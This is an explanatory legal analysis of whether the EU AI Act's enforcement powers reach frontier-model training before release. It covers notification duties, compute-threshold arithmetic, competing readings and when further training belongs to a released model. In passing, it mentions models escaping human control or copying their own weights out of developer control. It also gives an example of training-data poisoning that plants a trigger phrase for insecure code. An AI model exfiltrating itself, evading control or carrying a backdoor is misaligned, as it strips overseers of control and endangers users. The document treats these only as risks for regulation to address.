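# Whether the EU AI Act's enforcement powers can reach model training

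## What does the AI Act regulate, and who enforces it against model developers?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few practices, sets requirements for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices, and places duties on companies that build large general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces the duties on model builders. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine these companies and request that they take a model off the European market. A regulator worried about a dangerous model might want to act while the company is still training it. Whether the Act allows that depends on what it regulates and at which point in a model's development.

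### From plan to release

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, takes months to make. During planning, the developer decides how large the model will be and how much data it will learn from, runs small experiments, and reserves the computing hardware. Next comes pre-training, a long run in which the model acquires its general abilities by learning from an enormous body of text, and often images and sound. The result is a base model. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further, for example on good answers to questions, so that it follows instructions and refuses some harmful requests. The company's staff may then use the model to write code or to produce training data for the next one. This internal deployment can begin well before any customer has access. Finally, the developer releases the model to customers through an app or an application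 programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests, or publishes the weights, the numbers that training has set, for anyone to download.

In practice the stages overlap, and training often continues after release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore treat the whole process as one model's lifecycle, which begins at the start of the large pre-training run and includes everything the same developer does to the model afterwards. The Guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the Guidelines. The Act's central definitions, however, depend on a model's release rather than on the start of its training.

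### A law about products

This is because the Act's roles (provider, importer, distributor and so on) and its terms for market entry follow EU product law, such as the rules on medical devices, as the Austrian regulator RTR points out. The European Commission refers readers of the Guidelines to the Blue Guide, its general handbook on product rules, for the meaning of "placing on the market".

Product law of this type applies when a manufacturer puts a product on the market. A toy manufacturer has to design a safe toy, but the duty takes effect when the toy goes on sale, and the authority's strongest remedy is to remove it from sale. A prototype that is never released is largely outside the scheme. The AI Act adopts this approach, including an exclusion for research and development before release.

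The Act's geographic scope also depends on where a model is placed on the market rather than where it is trained. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever those companies are established (current wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer that trains a model in Texas and sells it in Paris is therefore covered because of the sales in Paris.

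### Systems, models and market terms

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models under separate rules. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is the trained component inside it. In a chatbot, for example, the model is the language model that generates the replies, and the system also includes the website, filters and user accounts. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for models apply regardless of how the models are later used.

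A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Because "a wide range" is hard to measure, the European Commission uses a rule of thumb: the model was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A FLOP is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. These criteria can wrongly include or exclude a model. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

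Four more terms determine who owes duties and when. The European Commission's *Article 3* page carries the official definitions:

- A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, paid or free. If company A commissions a model from company B and sells it as A's own, A is the provider.
- Placing on the market is the first making available of a system or model on the Union market. A company does this on the day it first lets European customers reach a new model through its API.
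- Making available on the market is any commercial supply of a system or model that is meant to be distributed or used on the Union market, again paid or free. If the same company later adds the model to a cloud service, it is making the model available there, though it placed the model on the market months before.
- Putting into service is the supply of an AI system for first use, either to a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) or for the provider's own use in the Union. A bank that builds a tool for screening CVs and starts using it in its Frankfurt office has put a system into service without selling anything.

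The Act defines "putting into service" only for AI systems, not for models. A developer that lets its engineers use a new model has therefore not put it into service under the Act. Read literally, the definition of provider also excludes a company that has trained a model but not placed it on the market.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

The heaviest duties concern models with systemic risk. The Act ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard changes as models advance. It also ties the risk to effects that can spread at scale and harm the Union market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's examples include models that could enable chemical, biological or nuclear attacks or large cyberattacks, or that could escape human control.

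Capabilities are hard to measure, and a developer cannot measure them at all before the model exists, so the Act uses computation as a stand-in. It presumes high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used in training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For large language models of the common dense type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the Guidelines give an approximation:

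C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 is a count of operations. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training procedure needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

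6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the threshold. One of the small models in the annex to the Guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reach. The European Commission gives an example using Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes the chips reach half of that. At that speed, 20,000 chips would need about 42 days for the 3.6 × 10^25 run and would cross the threshold on the twelfth day. An authority would have a few weeks to halt such a run.

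The training compute count covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes safety evaluations and failed experiments. Estimates may be off by 30%, which matters only for models close to the threshold.

A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to present systemic risk, but its provider can try to rebut this by showing that the model, exceptionally, does not. The Commission does not accept planned or existing safeguards as a reason, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

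Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the threshold in April as an outdated figure from 2023 that tens of models would pass within months. The article reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. An outdated threshold covers too many models, which is a problem for a regulator with limited staff. It matters less for the question of training halts, because a new frontier run will be far above the threshold.

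### The Commission's powers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

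The Commission alone enforces these duties. It acts through its AI Office, which is a part of the Commission and not an independent agency; Article 3(47) construes every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but they do not police the model duties. Against model providers the Commission has these powers:

- It can request documents and information from a provider (Article 91).
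- It can evaluate a model, and request access to it for that purpose (Article 92).
- It can request that a provider take measures to comply, or mitigate a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has brought to light (Article 93).
- It can request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it (also Article 93).
- It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

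The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only when these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It soon used one of those powers, however. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

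### When the rules took effect

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), but it applies in stages. The bans and definitions came first, on 2 February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, with two extra years for models already on the market by then. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the powers listed above. In the intervening year, it could designate models as posing systemic risk, and it held its dialogues with the companies.

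Shortly before that date, the Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus is best known for delaying the rules on high-risk AI systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and it banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

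The delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed their August start. The Omnibus also left the wording of the main corrective power unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 93* page marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and it marks none in that provision.

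These powers use the terms of product law. Article 3 defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting back or disabling a system that deployers already have. But the European Commission's Guidelines count the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, as well as a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control, and either could happen on the developer's servers before release. This raises the question of whether powers written for products on a market can stop the training of a model that is not yet on the market.

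## Does the Act apply before a model is placed on the market?

A developer can breach the Act during a training run only if it has duties at that point. The Act's provisions are inconsistent on whether it does. Under several articles, duties begin at release, but others require steps that make little sense unless developers take them earlier. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how to reconcile these provisions, and the Commission's published answers conflict with one another.

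### Provisions that tie the Act to release

For general-purpose models, the only trigger in Article 2(1)(a) is placing on the market, and the article does not mention training. Article 1(2)(e), which lists what the Act lays down for these models, likewise covers only rules for placing them on the market. Recital 1, which Mishcon de Reya's *EU UK AI Navigator* reproduces, includes "the development" among the matters the Act harmonises, but it concerns AI systems.

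Under the more direct exclusion in Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Developers must still carry out these activities in line with applicable Union law, which must mean other laws, such as data protection, because including the AI Act itself would cancel the exclusion. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a term the Act defines for AI systems. The legislature therefore wrote an exception to Article 2(8) without including the duties of model developers in it. The redline by Osborne Clarke shows that the Omnibus left Article 2(8) unchanged in July 2026, though it amended the paragraph immediately above, on data protection law.

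The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers the development of commercial products as well as laboratory science. Recital 25 deals separately with product-oriented research, testing and development, and leaves them outside the Act until the result is released, when the company must comply. Training a future commercial chatbot is clearly product-oriented development. Article 2(6) separately excludes models built and used solely for scientific research, even after first use. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that people in the field tend to overrate these exclusions and that the Act applies to far more research than they assume.

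On its face, Article 3(63) goes further than Article 2(8). Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release. Every duty in the Act's chapter on these models applies to a "general-purpose AI model", so if a model in training is not one, none of those duties apply to it.

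Read literally, however, that exception fits experimental models better than a product still in development. A company uses a prototype to try out an idea, but it does not obviously "use" a half-trained flagship model for development, because the flagship is what it is developing. Recital 97 narrows the exception further, to models that a company uses for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping.

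The definition of provider is also relevant because it covers only a company that "places" its model on the market. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) quotes an earlier draft that covered anyone who developed an AI system "with a view to placing it on the market". Under that wording, a developer who intended to sell a system could be a provider from the first day of work. The change supports the view that the Act does not apply before release, but only moderately, because the draft definition concerned systems and did not mention general-purpose models, and the change alone does not show that legislators had training runs in mind.

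Recital 97 states most plainly that the obligations for providers of general-purpose models should apply once the models are on the market. But because this statement is in a recital, its legal effect is limited.

### Provisions that reach back into training

The duty to notify is the best evidence that the Act applies before a model is placed on the market. Under Article 52(1), a provider must tell the Commission about a model with high-impact capabilities within two weeks after the model meets that condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The future tense implies that a company can know its model will meet the condition before it does. According to Recital 112, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, this is possible because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the computing power up front, so they can know before training ends whether the model will meet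 the condition. The recital adds that the notice helps the AI Office anticipate the arrival of such models on the market and lets companies start talking to the Office early, and a notice sent after release would serve neither purpose.

The 42-day run in the compute example crosses the threshold on the twelfth day. If the company's two weeks to notify started only then, its notice would be due by day 26, with more than two weeks of training left. In practice the deadline comes sooner, because the company knew the size of the run when it reserved the chips. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* reports that the Commission's Guidelines call for developers to estimate the total compute before starting a large run and to notify if the estimate is above the threshold. A company that settled its plans a month ahead would have to notify about two weeks before training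 began. The Omnibus did not change this duty; the European Commission's *Article 52* page shows no amendment to it.

Article 54 also requires a developer established outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes. This duty is a formality, but the article uses the word "provider" for a company that has not yet released the model in question, which the definition in Article 3(3) seems to rule out.

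Article 53 is less clear about when its duties begin. Under Annex XI, the documentation it requires must at least describe the design of the model and of the training process, the main choices and the reasons for them, the data and where it came from, the computing power and training time, and the energy used. A company that kept no notes would struggle to reconstruct all of this a year later, so the duty affects training in practice, whatever its legal start date. However, if the provider does not know how much energy the model consumed, Annex XI lets it work out the figure from the computing power. That allowance would be odd if the Act obliged companies to keep these records during training.

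Article 55(1)(b) contains the duty most relevant to a training halt. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* quotes it from the consolidated text of July 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources, that may stem from "the development", the placing on the market or the use of the model. The duty therefore lists development separately from placing on the market. If a risk that stems from training is serious enough, the obvious way to mitigate it is to stop training, so it matters a great deal when this duty begins.

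Two recitals support applying the Act before a model is placed on the market. According to Recital 110, systemic risks can arise along a model's entire lifecycle. The recital's examples include models that copy themselves or train other models, which can happen without any customers. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page states that providers should carry out the necessary evaluations of a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and take appropriate measures throughout its lifecycle. The matching article, 55(1)(a), requires evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) but does not specify when.

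### The Commission's answers

The European Commission addressed the conflict in its questions and answers on general-purpose models. It accepts Article 2(8) "as a general matter" but adds that certain duties "explicitly or implicitly pertain to the development phase" of models that a company intends to place on the market but has not yet placed there. It names the duties to notify, to document training and testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and relies on the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b). The AI Office expects its discussions with developers of the largest models to begin early in that phase.

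This is the most explicit official statement in favour of duties during training, but its reasoning has gaps. It quotes the definition of a general-purpose model but stops just before the exception for research, development and prototyping, and never explains how that exception fits. It also treats three different duties as one group, though only the notification duty plainly refers to a time before release. The Commission promised to clarify the matter later.

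The Guidelines of July 2025 were the natural place for the promised clarification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares them with the earlier draft, recalls the promise and finds one explicit answer, which is that a notice may be due before training ends, and so before release. It reads the final text as generally applying the duties from the first supply on the Union market.

Other Commission pages do not settle the question. In its FAQ on the Guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to notify it "when developing" a model with systemic risk. According to the same page, a company that unsuccessfully argues that its model is harmless owes the systemic-risk duties "from the moment the model meets the compute threshold". A new frontier model meets the threshold during pre-training, on day 12 in the 42-day example. But the page also limits the duties to companies that place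 models on the Union market. The European Commission's more general page, *Scope and objectives*, lists research, development and prototyping before release among the exemptions and does not mention notification or systemic risk.

These pages do not bind a court, but they affect what the Commission will try. An official who believes that Article 55 applies during training can start talks with a developer on that basis, and most developers would probably rather talk than litigate. If a developer refused, the Commission would have to defend its view in court.

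### How the Court would approach it

The Court of Justice interprets a provision by its wording, its context and the purpose of the rules it belongs to, as it said in *Merck* (1983). It held in *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989) that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one, and in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from an act's provisions. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, cites both cases when discussing the legal effect of Recitals 97 and 109.

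The rule weakens both sides' arguments, because Recital 97 cannot postpone a notice that Article 52 requires earlier, and Recital 114 cannot create a model-evaluation duty that Article 55 does not impose. A recital can help determine when a duty applies if the article does not specify this. Articles 53 and 55 do not specify it, but the recitals that could help conflict with each other.

The Court also prefers interpretations that give every provision some effect, which favours giving weight to the words "will be met". It reads exceptions narrowly too, but whether this principle applies to Article 2(8) is disputed. Pistillo argues that it does not, because Article 2(8) is not an exception. On his account, Article 2(1) applies the Act when a company deploys or releases something, and Article 2(8) covers the time before that, so the two paragraphs describe the same boundary. His argument is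 convincing for general-purpose models, since Article 2(1)(a) would exclude training even without Article 2(8).

Lawyers who specialise in these provisions expect disagreement. Christoph Winter, the general editor of a commentary on them, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential ones allow more than one reasonable interpretation. On the present question there are three candidates:

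- **Release-only.** The Act has no bearing on development. Duties begin when the company places the model on the market and govern what it does from then on.
- **Look-back.** Duties begin at release, but to meet them the company must already have done certain things during development, such as recording how it trained the model and testing it.
- **Development-phase.** Duties apply during the development of any model that the company means to place on the EU market, so it can be in breach while the run is still going.

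They give different results for a model that never reaches the market. The table excludes internal use because Recital 97 treats some of it as placing the model on the market.

| What the developer does | Release-only | Look-back | Development-phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model in the EU | Must comply from release day; nothing it did in training is a breach | Must have its records and evaluations ready on release day | Must comply once it knows the run will cross the threshold |
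| Plans an EU release, then shelves the model | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes duties until it drops the plan |
| Never plans an EU release | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |

As the bottom row shows, the Act does not cover a model that its developer never intends to bring to Europe under any of these readings, however dangerous the training may be. The dispute is about models intended for the EU market, which in practice include most large commercial models.

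### If nothing applies until release

The release-only reading takes Articles 2(1)(a), 2(8), 3(3) and 3(63) at face value. It is easy to apply because a company knows the day on which it opens a model to European customers. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment EU AI Act*, a summary of an earlier memorandum, took much the same view, placing planning, pre-training and post-training that precede any deployment outside the Act. Pistillo is more cautious in his chapter of May 2026, where he concludes that the exclusion could cover all three activities or only some of them. He also separates the question of internal use from the duties, such as those in Article 55, that providers may owe before public release for models that the Act covers.

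Article 52(1) is hard to reconcile with the view that no duty exists before release. On that view, nobody would ever have to notify the Commission that a model in training will cross the threshold, and half of the sentence that sets out the notification duty would seem to have no purpose.

A defender can reasonably reply that the words "will be met" have a use even if the Act does not reach unreleased models, because some models gain capability after release. Suppose a company has sold a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and now plans to add 4 × 10^24 FLOP of further training. The words apply to this case because the model is already on the market and the company knows that the further training will take it over the threshold.

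The reply is plausible if we read only Article 52(1), but it conflicts with Recital 112, which describes notices as a way to anticipate models coming onto the market, especially those that developers plan to release as open source. A notice can serve that purpose only if it is given before the model is on the market. The recital can legitimately be used to settle the question because the wording of Article 52(1) allows both readings.

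The Act's purpose also counts against the release-only reading, especially for models with published weights. Anyone can copy the weights within minutes of release, and the developer cannot take them back, so an evaluation that starts on release day comes too late to change anything. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that providers of such models may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before an open-source release. Under a strict release-only reading, they would have no duty to do so.

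### If duties begin at release but look back

On the look-back reading, a developer must meet the conditions in Articles 53 and 55 on the day it releases a model, which it can do only if it has worked properly beforehand. Similarly, product law lets a toy manufacturer choose when to test a toy, as long as it does so before selling it.

Providers of high-risk systems must make sure that a system meets the Act's requirements before they place it on the market or put it into service, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. Under Article 17(1)(f), their quality management must cover data collection, labelling and other data operations that they perform "before and for the purpose of" placing the system on the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites this provision to support treating the Act's data requirements for high-risk systems as requirements to meet before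 deployment. The provision is a useful parallel for general-purpose models because it shows that the legislature regulated development through the resulting product.

The Act's copyright duty is a closer parallel. Under Recital 106, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market should follow that duty, wherever in the world the copyright-relevant acts behind the training took place. If a company copied books in Oregon to train a model and released it in Europe two years later, the release would let the Union ask about the copying.

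The look-back reading also fits the words "the development" in Article 55(1)(b). For example, an attacker might plant documents in the training data so that the finished model writes insecure code whenever its input contains a certain phrase. The risk stems from development, but it threatens later users. A duty that begins at release can cover such a risk, which also fits the article's reference to the "sources" of risks. So the word "development" does not prove that the duty applies during development.

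The risk of theft is harder to reconcile with the view that the Act applies only from release. If the Article 55 duty to protect a model against attack began at release, a developer could leave its finished weights poorly guarded until launch without breaching the Act, although the weights are the same file before launch and just as useful to a thief. The same problem arises if a model copies itself out of its developer's control during a test. Good records prepared for release would not prevent either event.

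The natural answer is that the Act is a market law and tolerates gaps outside the market. Its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which supports measures for the internal market. Article 3(65) of the Act also defines systemic risk partly by effects that can spread at scale across the value chain, which normally starts with someone supplying something. This explains why the gap exists but does not close it. Article 1 lists a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights among the Act's purposes, and a court that cared most about those protective purposes would find the answer unsatisfying.

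The notice under Article 52 also does not fit the look-back reading, unless it is treated as an exception. Allowing that exception weakens the reading only slightly. Article 2(8) excludes development *activity*, and a duty to notify the Commission does not regulate how a company trains. The company may still choose any data, method or size of run, and only has to report one fact about a product it plans to sell. A specific rule also normally prevails over a general one, and Article 52(1) is much more specific than Article 2(8).

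### If duties apply during development

The case for the development-phase reading starts from this same exception. If Article 52 requires a notice about a model in training, that model must already be a "general-purpose AI model", since that is the term Article 52 uses. The exception in Article 3(63) for research and prototyping therefore cannot cover a flagship model intended for release. A definition should mean the same thing throughout the Act, so if the flagship is a general-purpose model for Article 52, it is also one for Articles 53 and 55. The company must likewise count as its "provider" before release, as Article 54 assumes. With these definitions met, Articles 53 and 55 apply by their own terms, and Article 55(1)(b) expressly mentions development.

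This argument is better than the one in the Commission's questions and answers, and it rebuts a good part of the case for exclusion. It does not overcome Article 2(8), which excludes a kind of activity from the Act regardless of how a model or a provider is defined. Training is development activity on any normal use of the words. A notice is compatible with Article 2(8) for the reason given above, but a duty to mitigate risks during training is hard, if not impossible, to reconcile with it, because that duty would dictate how the company trains and might require it to stop.

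Supporters can reply that Article 2(8) is meant to protect research, and that a company is no longer doing research worth protecting once it has announced a product and reserved the chips. This is a reasonable policy argument, but Article 2(8) also exempts "development activity", and Recital 25 puts product-oriented development outside the Act until release. The supporters would have to persuade the Court to read Article 2(8) more narrowly than its wording, even though the recital supports that wording.

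Another problem is that duties would have applied in March only if the company then intended to release the model in Europe, and companies change their minds. A developer under pressure could say that it had not decided. The enacted definition of provider replaces the draft's "with a view to" with actual release, which reads like an attempt to avoid this kind of inquiry.

The Commission could feasibly establish whether a developer intends to place a model on the EU market by looking at its past releases, its contracts with European customers, its launch plans and its own notification. A company that had launched every earlier model in France and Germany would not be very believable if it claimed to be undecided. Those who apply EU law often have to establish what a company intended, for instance in competition cases.

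This problem is worse when the Commission imposes a penalty, because the Court held in *Könecke* (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A developer fined for continuing to train would argue that, under Article 2(8), no duty applied. It could also argue that the content of the duty is vague. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible and uncertain legal category. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined a developer for failing to send a notice, because Article 52 itself sets the deadline.

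For these reasons, the look-back reading, with early notification as an exception, has the best chance in court. It gives effect to every article, although it deals weakly with theft and escape before release. The development-phase reading is a respectable minority position that the Commission partly supports, and a court that relied heavily on the lifecycle language in Recitals 110 and 114 could adopt it. The release-only reading is the least likely of the three to survive intact, because of Article 52.

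A developer might find in week three of training that its half-trained model can help build a biological weapon. On the development-phase reading, it has a legal duty to mitigate the risk at once, and pausing the run may be the only adequate measure. On the look-back reading, it has no duty under Article 55 at that point. It may finish training, but it must have dealt with the risk by the time it releases the model.

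A company may also notify the Commission about a model and then decide not to release it. Article 52 provides no procedure for withdrawing the notice and does not specify what happens to the model's classification. If the duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin only when a model is released, they would never apply to this one, even if the company kept the finished weights on its servers for years.

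## When does further training belong to a model already on the market?

Companies usually keep training a model after they release it. They improve it, sell the improved version under a new version number, derive smaller and cheaper models from it, and eventually pre-train a successor. Whether the Act covers this work depends on what counts as one model, because Article 2(8) excludes development only until the company places the model on the market. If the further training belongs to a model that European customers already use, the exclusion no longer applies, Articles 53 and 55 apply in full, and an order about the marketed model may reach its training too. If the work produces a new model, the exclusion applies until the company places that model on the market.

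In the earlier example, a developer finds in week three of a run that its model can help build a biological weapon. If it is pre-training a new model, it probably has no duty under Article 55 until release. But if the run is further training of a model it already sells in the Union, it must mitigate the risk at once, whether or not Article 55 also covers the development of models before their release.

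### The Commission's rule

The Act contains no test for when one model becomes another. The European Commission's Guidelines fill this gap with the lifecycle rule, under which work done by a provider, or on its behalf, after the large pre-training run belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The large pre-training run is the one that builds the model's general capabilities, as opposed to the small experiments before it and the fine-tuning after it. The Commission chose this broad reading because some common techniques make models hard to separate, such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantisation (storing the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware) and merging the weights of several models.

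Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle and take more thorough measures before "key decisions". The Guidelines do not list these decisions, but starting a large new training run on a released model would be an obvious candidate.

The rule doesn't limit how much further training a model can receive and still count as the same model. In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the AI Office had proposed such a limit. A provider's own modification could create a distinct model if it used more than a third of the compute threshold for the model's legal class, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. The AI Office warned that this part of the draft, especially its focus on the pre-training run, was likely to change. The final guidelines kept the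 focus on pre-training but dropped the one-third test for the original provider, as Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) points out.

### What goes into the compute count

Further training can take a released model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the European Commission expects providers of models below it to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle. A provider could object that Recital 111 counts activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", which might leave out training after release. This objection is weaker for a new version, since the provider trains that version before deploying it.

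As a general rule, providers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even samples that are later discarded, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. A provider that merges existing weights or starts a run from them also counts the compute that produced those weights. Providers do not count the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during training, or the parent model in distillation.

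### When another company does the training

A different test applies when company B modifies a model that company A developed. B becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether B used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the earlier example, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, B would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If B does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

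Once B meets the threshold, its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. But if A's model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that B's does too, and B must notify the Commission. It may be unclear who modified the model, for instance when B fine-tunes A's model through A's API. The Commission would then look in particular at who controls the weights.

The Commission supports this test with a passage from the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It does not apply the passage to the original provider, A, explaining that A cannot reasonably foresee how a large modification by B will change the risk. That is a good reason to give B its own duties, but it has little to do with whether the model is still the same one, since a large training run changes a model just as much when A pays for it.

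### One model through four steps

Suppose the company with the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model has sold it in the Union since January and now takes four further steps.

| Step | Same model under the Guidelines? | How sure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the released model | Yes | Clear in the Guidelines, and likely to hold in court |
| New version from the same base model | Yes | Clear in the Guidelines, but open to challenge in court |
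| Smaller model distilled from it | Unsettled | Low confidence either way |
| Fresh pre-training run | No | Close to certain |

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the company uses 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this, half as much as the original training. The Guidelines treat the result as the same model because it comes from the same pre-training run. Under the draft, that much compute would have been enough for the AI Office to presume a distinct model, and another company that used it would have become a provider. The original developer's case for calling the result a new model is weakest when it trains the same weights its customers use and sends them the result as an update.

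In the second step, the company goes back to the base model, post-trains it differently and sells the result as version 2. The new name makes no difference under the Guidelines. In court, the company would start with Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, according to which general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models". The recital does not limit this to modifications by other companies, and if version 2 can do things that version 1 could not, "new model" is a fair description in ordinary language. A recital cannot override an article, but no article deals with the point. The Commission could reply that "may" leaves room for fine-tuning that does not create a new model, and that duties covering a model's whole lifecycle would have little effect if every version began a new lifecycle.

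This step matters most for training halts. On the Commission's reading, version 2 belongs to a model already on the market, even while the company is still training that version in private. The Commission could therefore argue that the Act covers version 2 before any customer has seen it.

A distilled model, a smaller "student" that the company trains on text written by the large parent model, is harder to classify. It could count as part of the same model, because its training is development downstream of the original pre-training run. It could also count as a new model, because it has its own parameters and learned its general abilities in its own large run. The annex to the Guidelines allows for both possibilities, since it leaves out the parent's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The student is probably a new model if the company trains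 it from random starting weights, and probably the same model if the company makes it by cutting down the parent's weights and retraining them briefly.

The answer can decide whether the student has systemic risk. Suppose it has 40 billion parameters and learns from 5 trillion tokens:

- Training the student takes 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter of the 400-billion-parameter parent for each token, or 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

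The total of 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP is about half the threshold. If the company generates three times as much text and keeps the best third, generating the text takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the total rises to 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The company could bring the count down to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing all the generated text. These totals don't matter if the student is the same model as its parent, because the Commission already presumes that model to have systemic risk.

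A fresh pre-training run starts a new lifecycle, even if the company keeps the brand name and uses the old model to generate training data. The draft stated this expressly, and it follows from the final text. It is less clear whether a company that continues pre-training its existing weights, for example on another 10 trillion tokens, is further developing the old model or creating a new one. The compute rule requires the company to add the old compute to the new, but it does not resolve this.

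### What companies gain from either label

A company would prefer each version to be a new model if it wants to keep its training outside the Act until release. It would also prefer this if it expects the Commission to restrict its current model, because an order about that model might not cover the successor. But each new model needs its own documentation, public summary of the training content and, above the threshold, notification. The company also has to be able to show that the model had its own pre-training run. The documentation must cover the training process, so the Commission should be able to detect mere relabelling by comparing the records of two versions to see whether they share a base.

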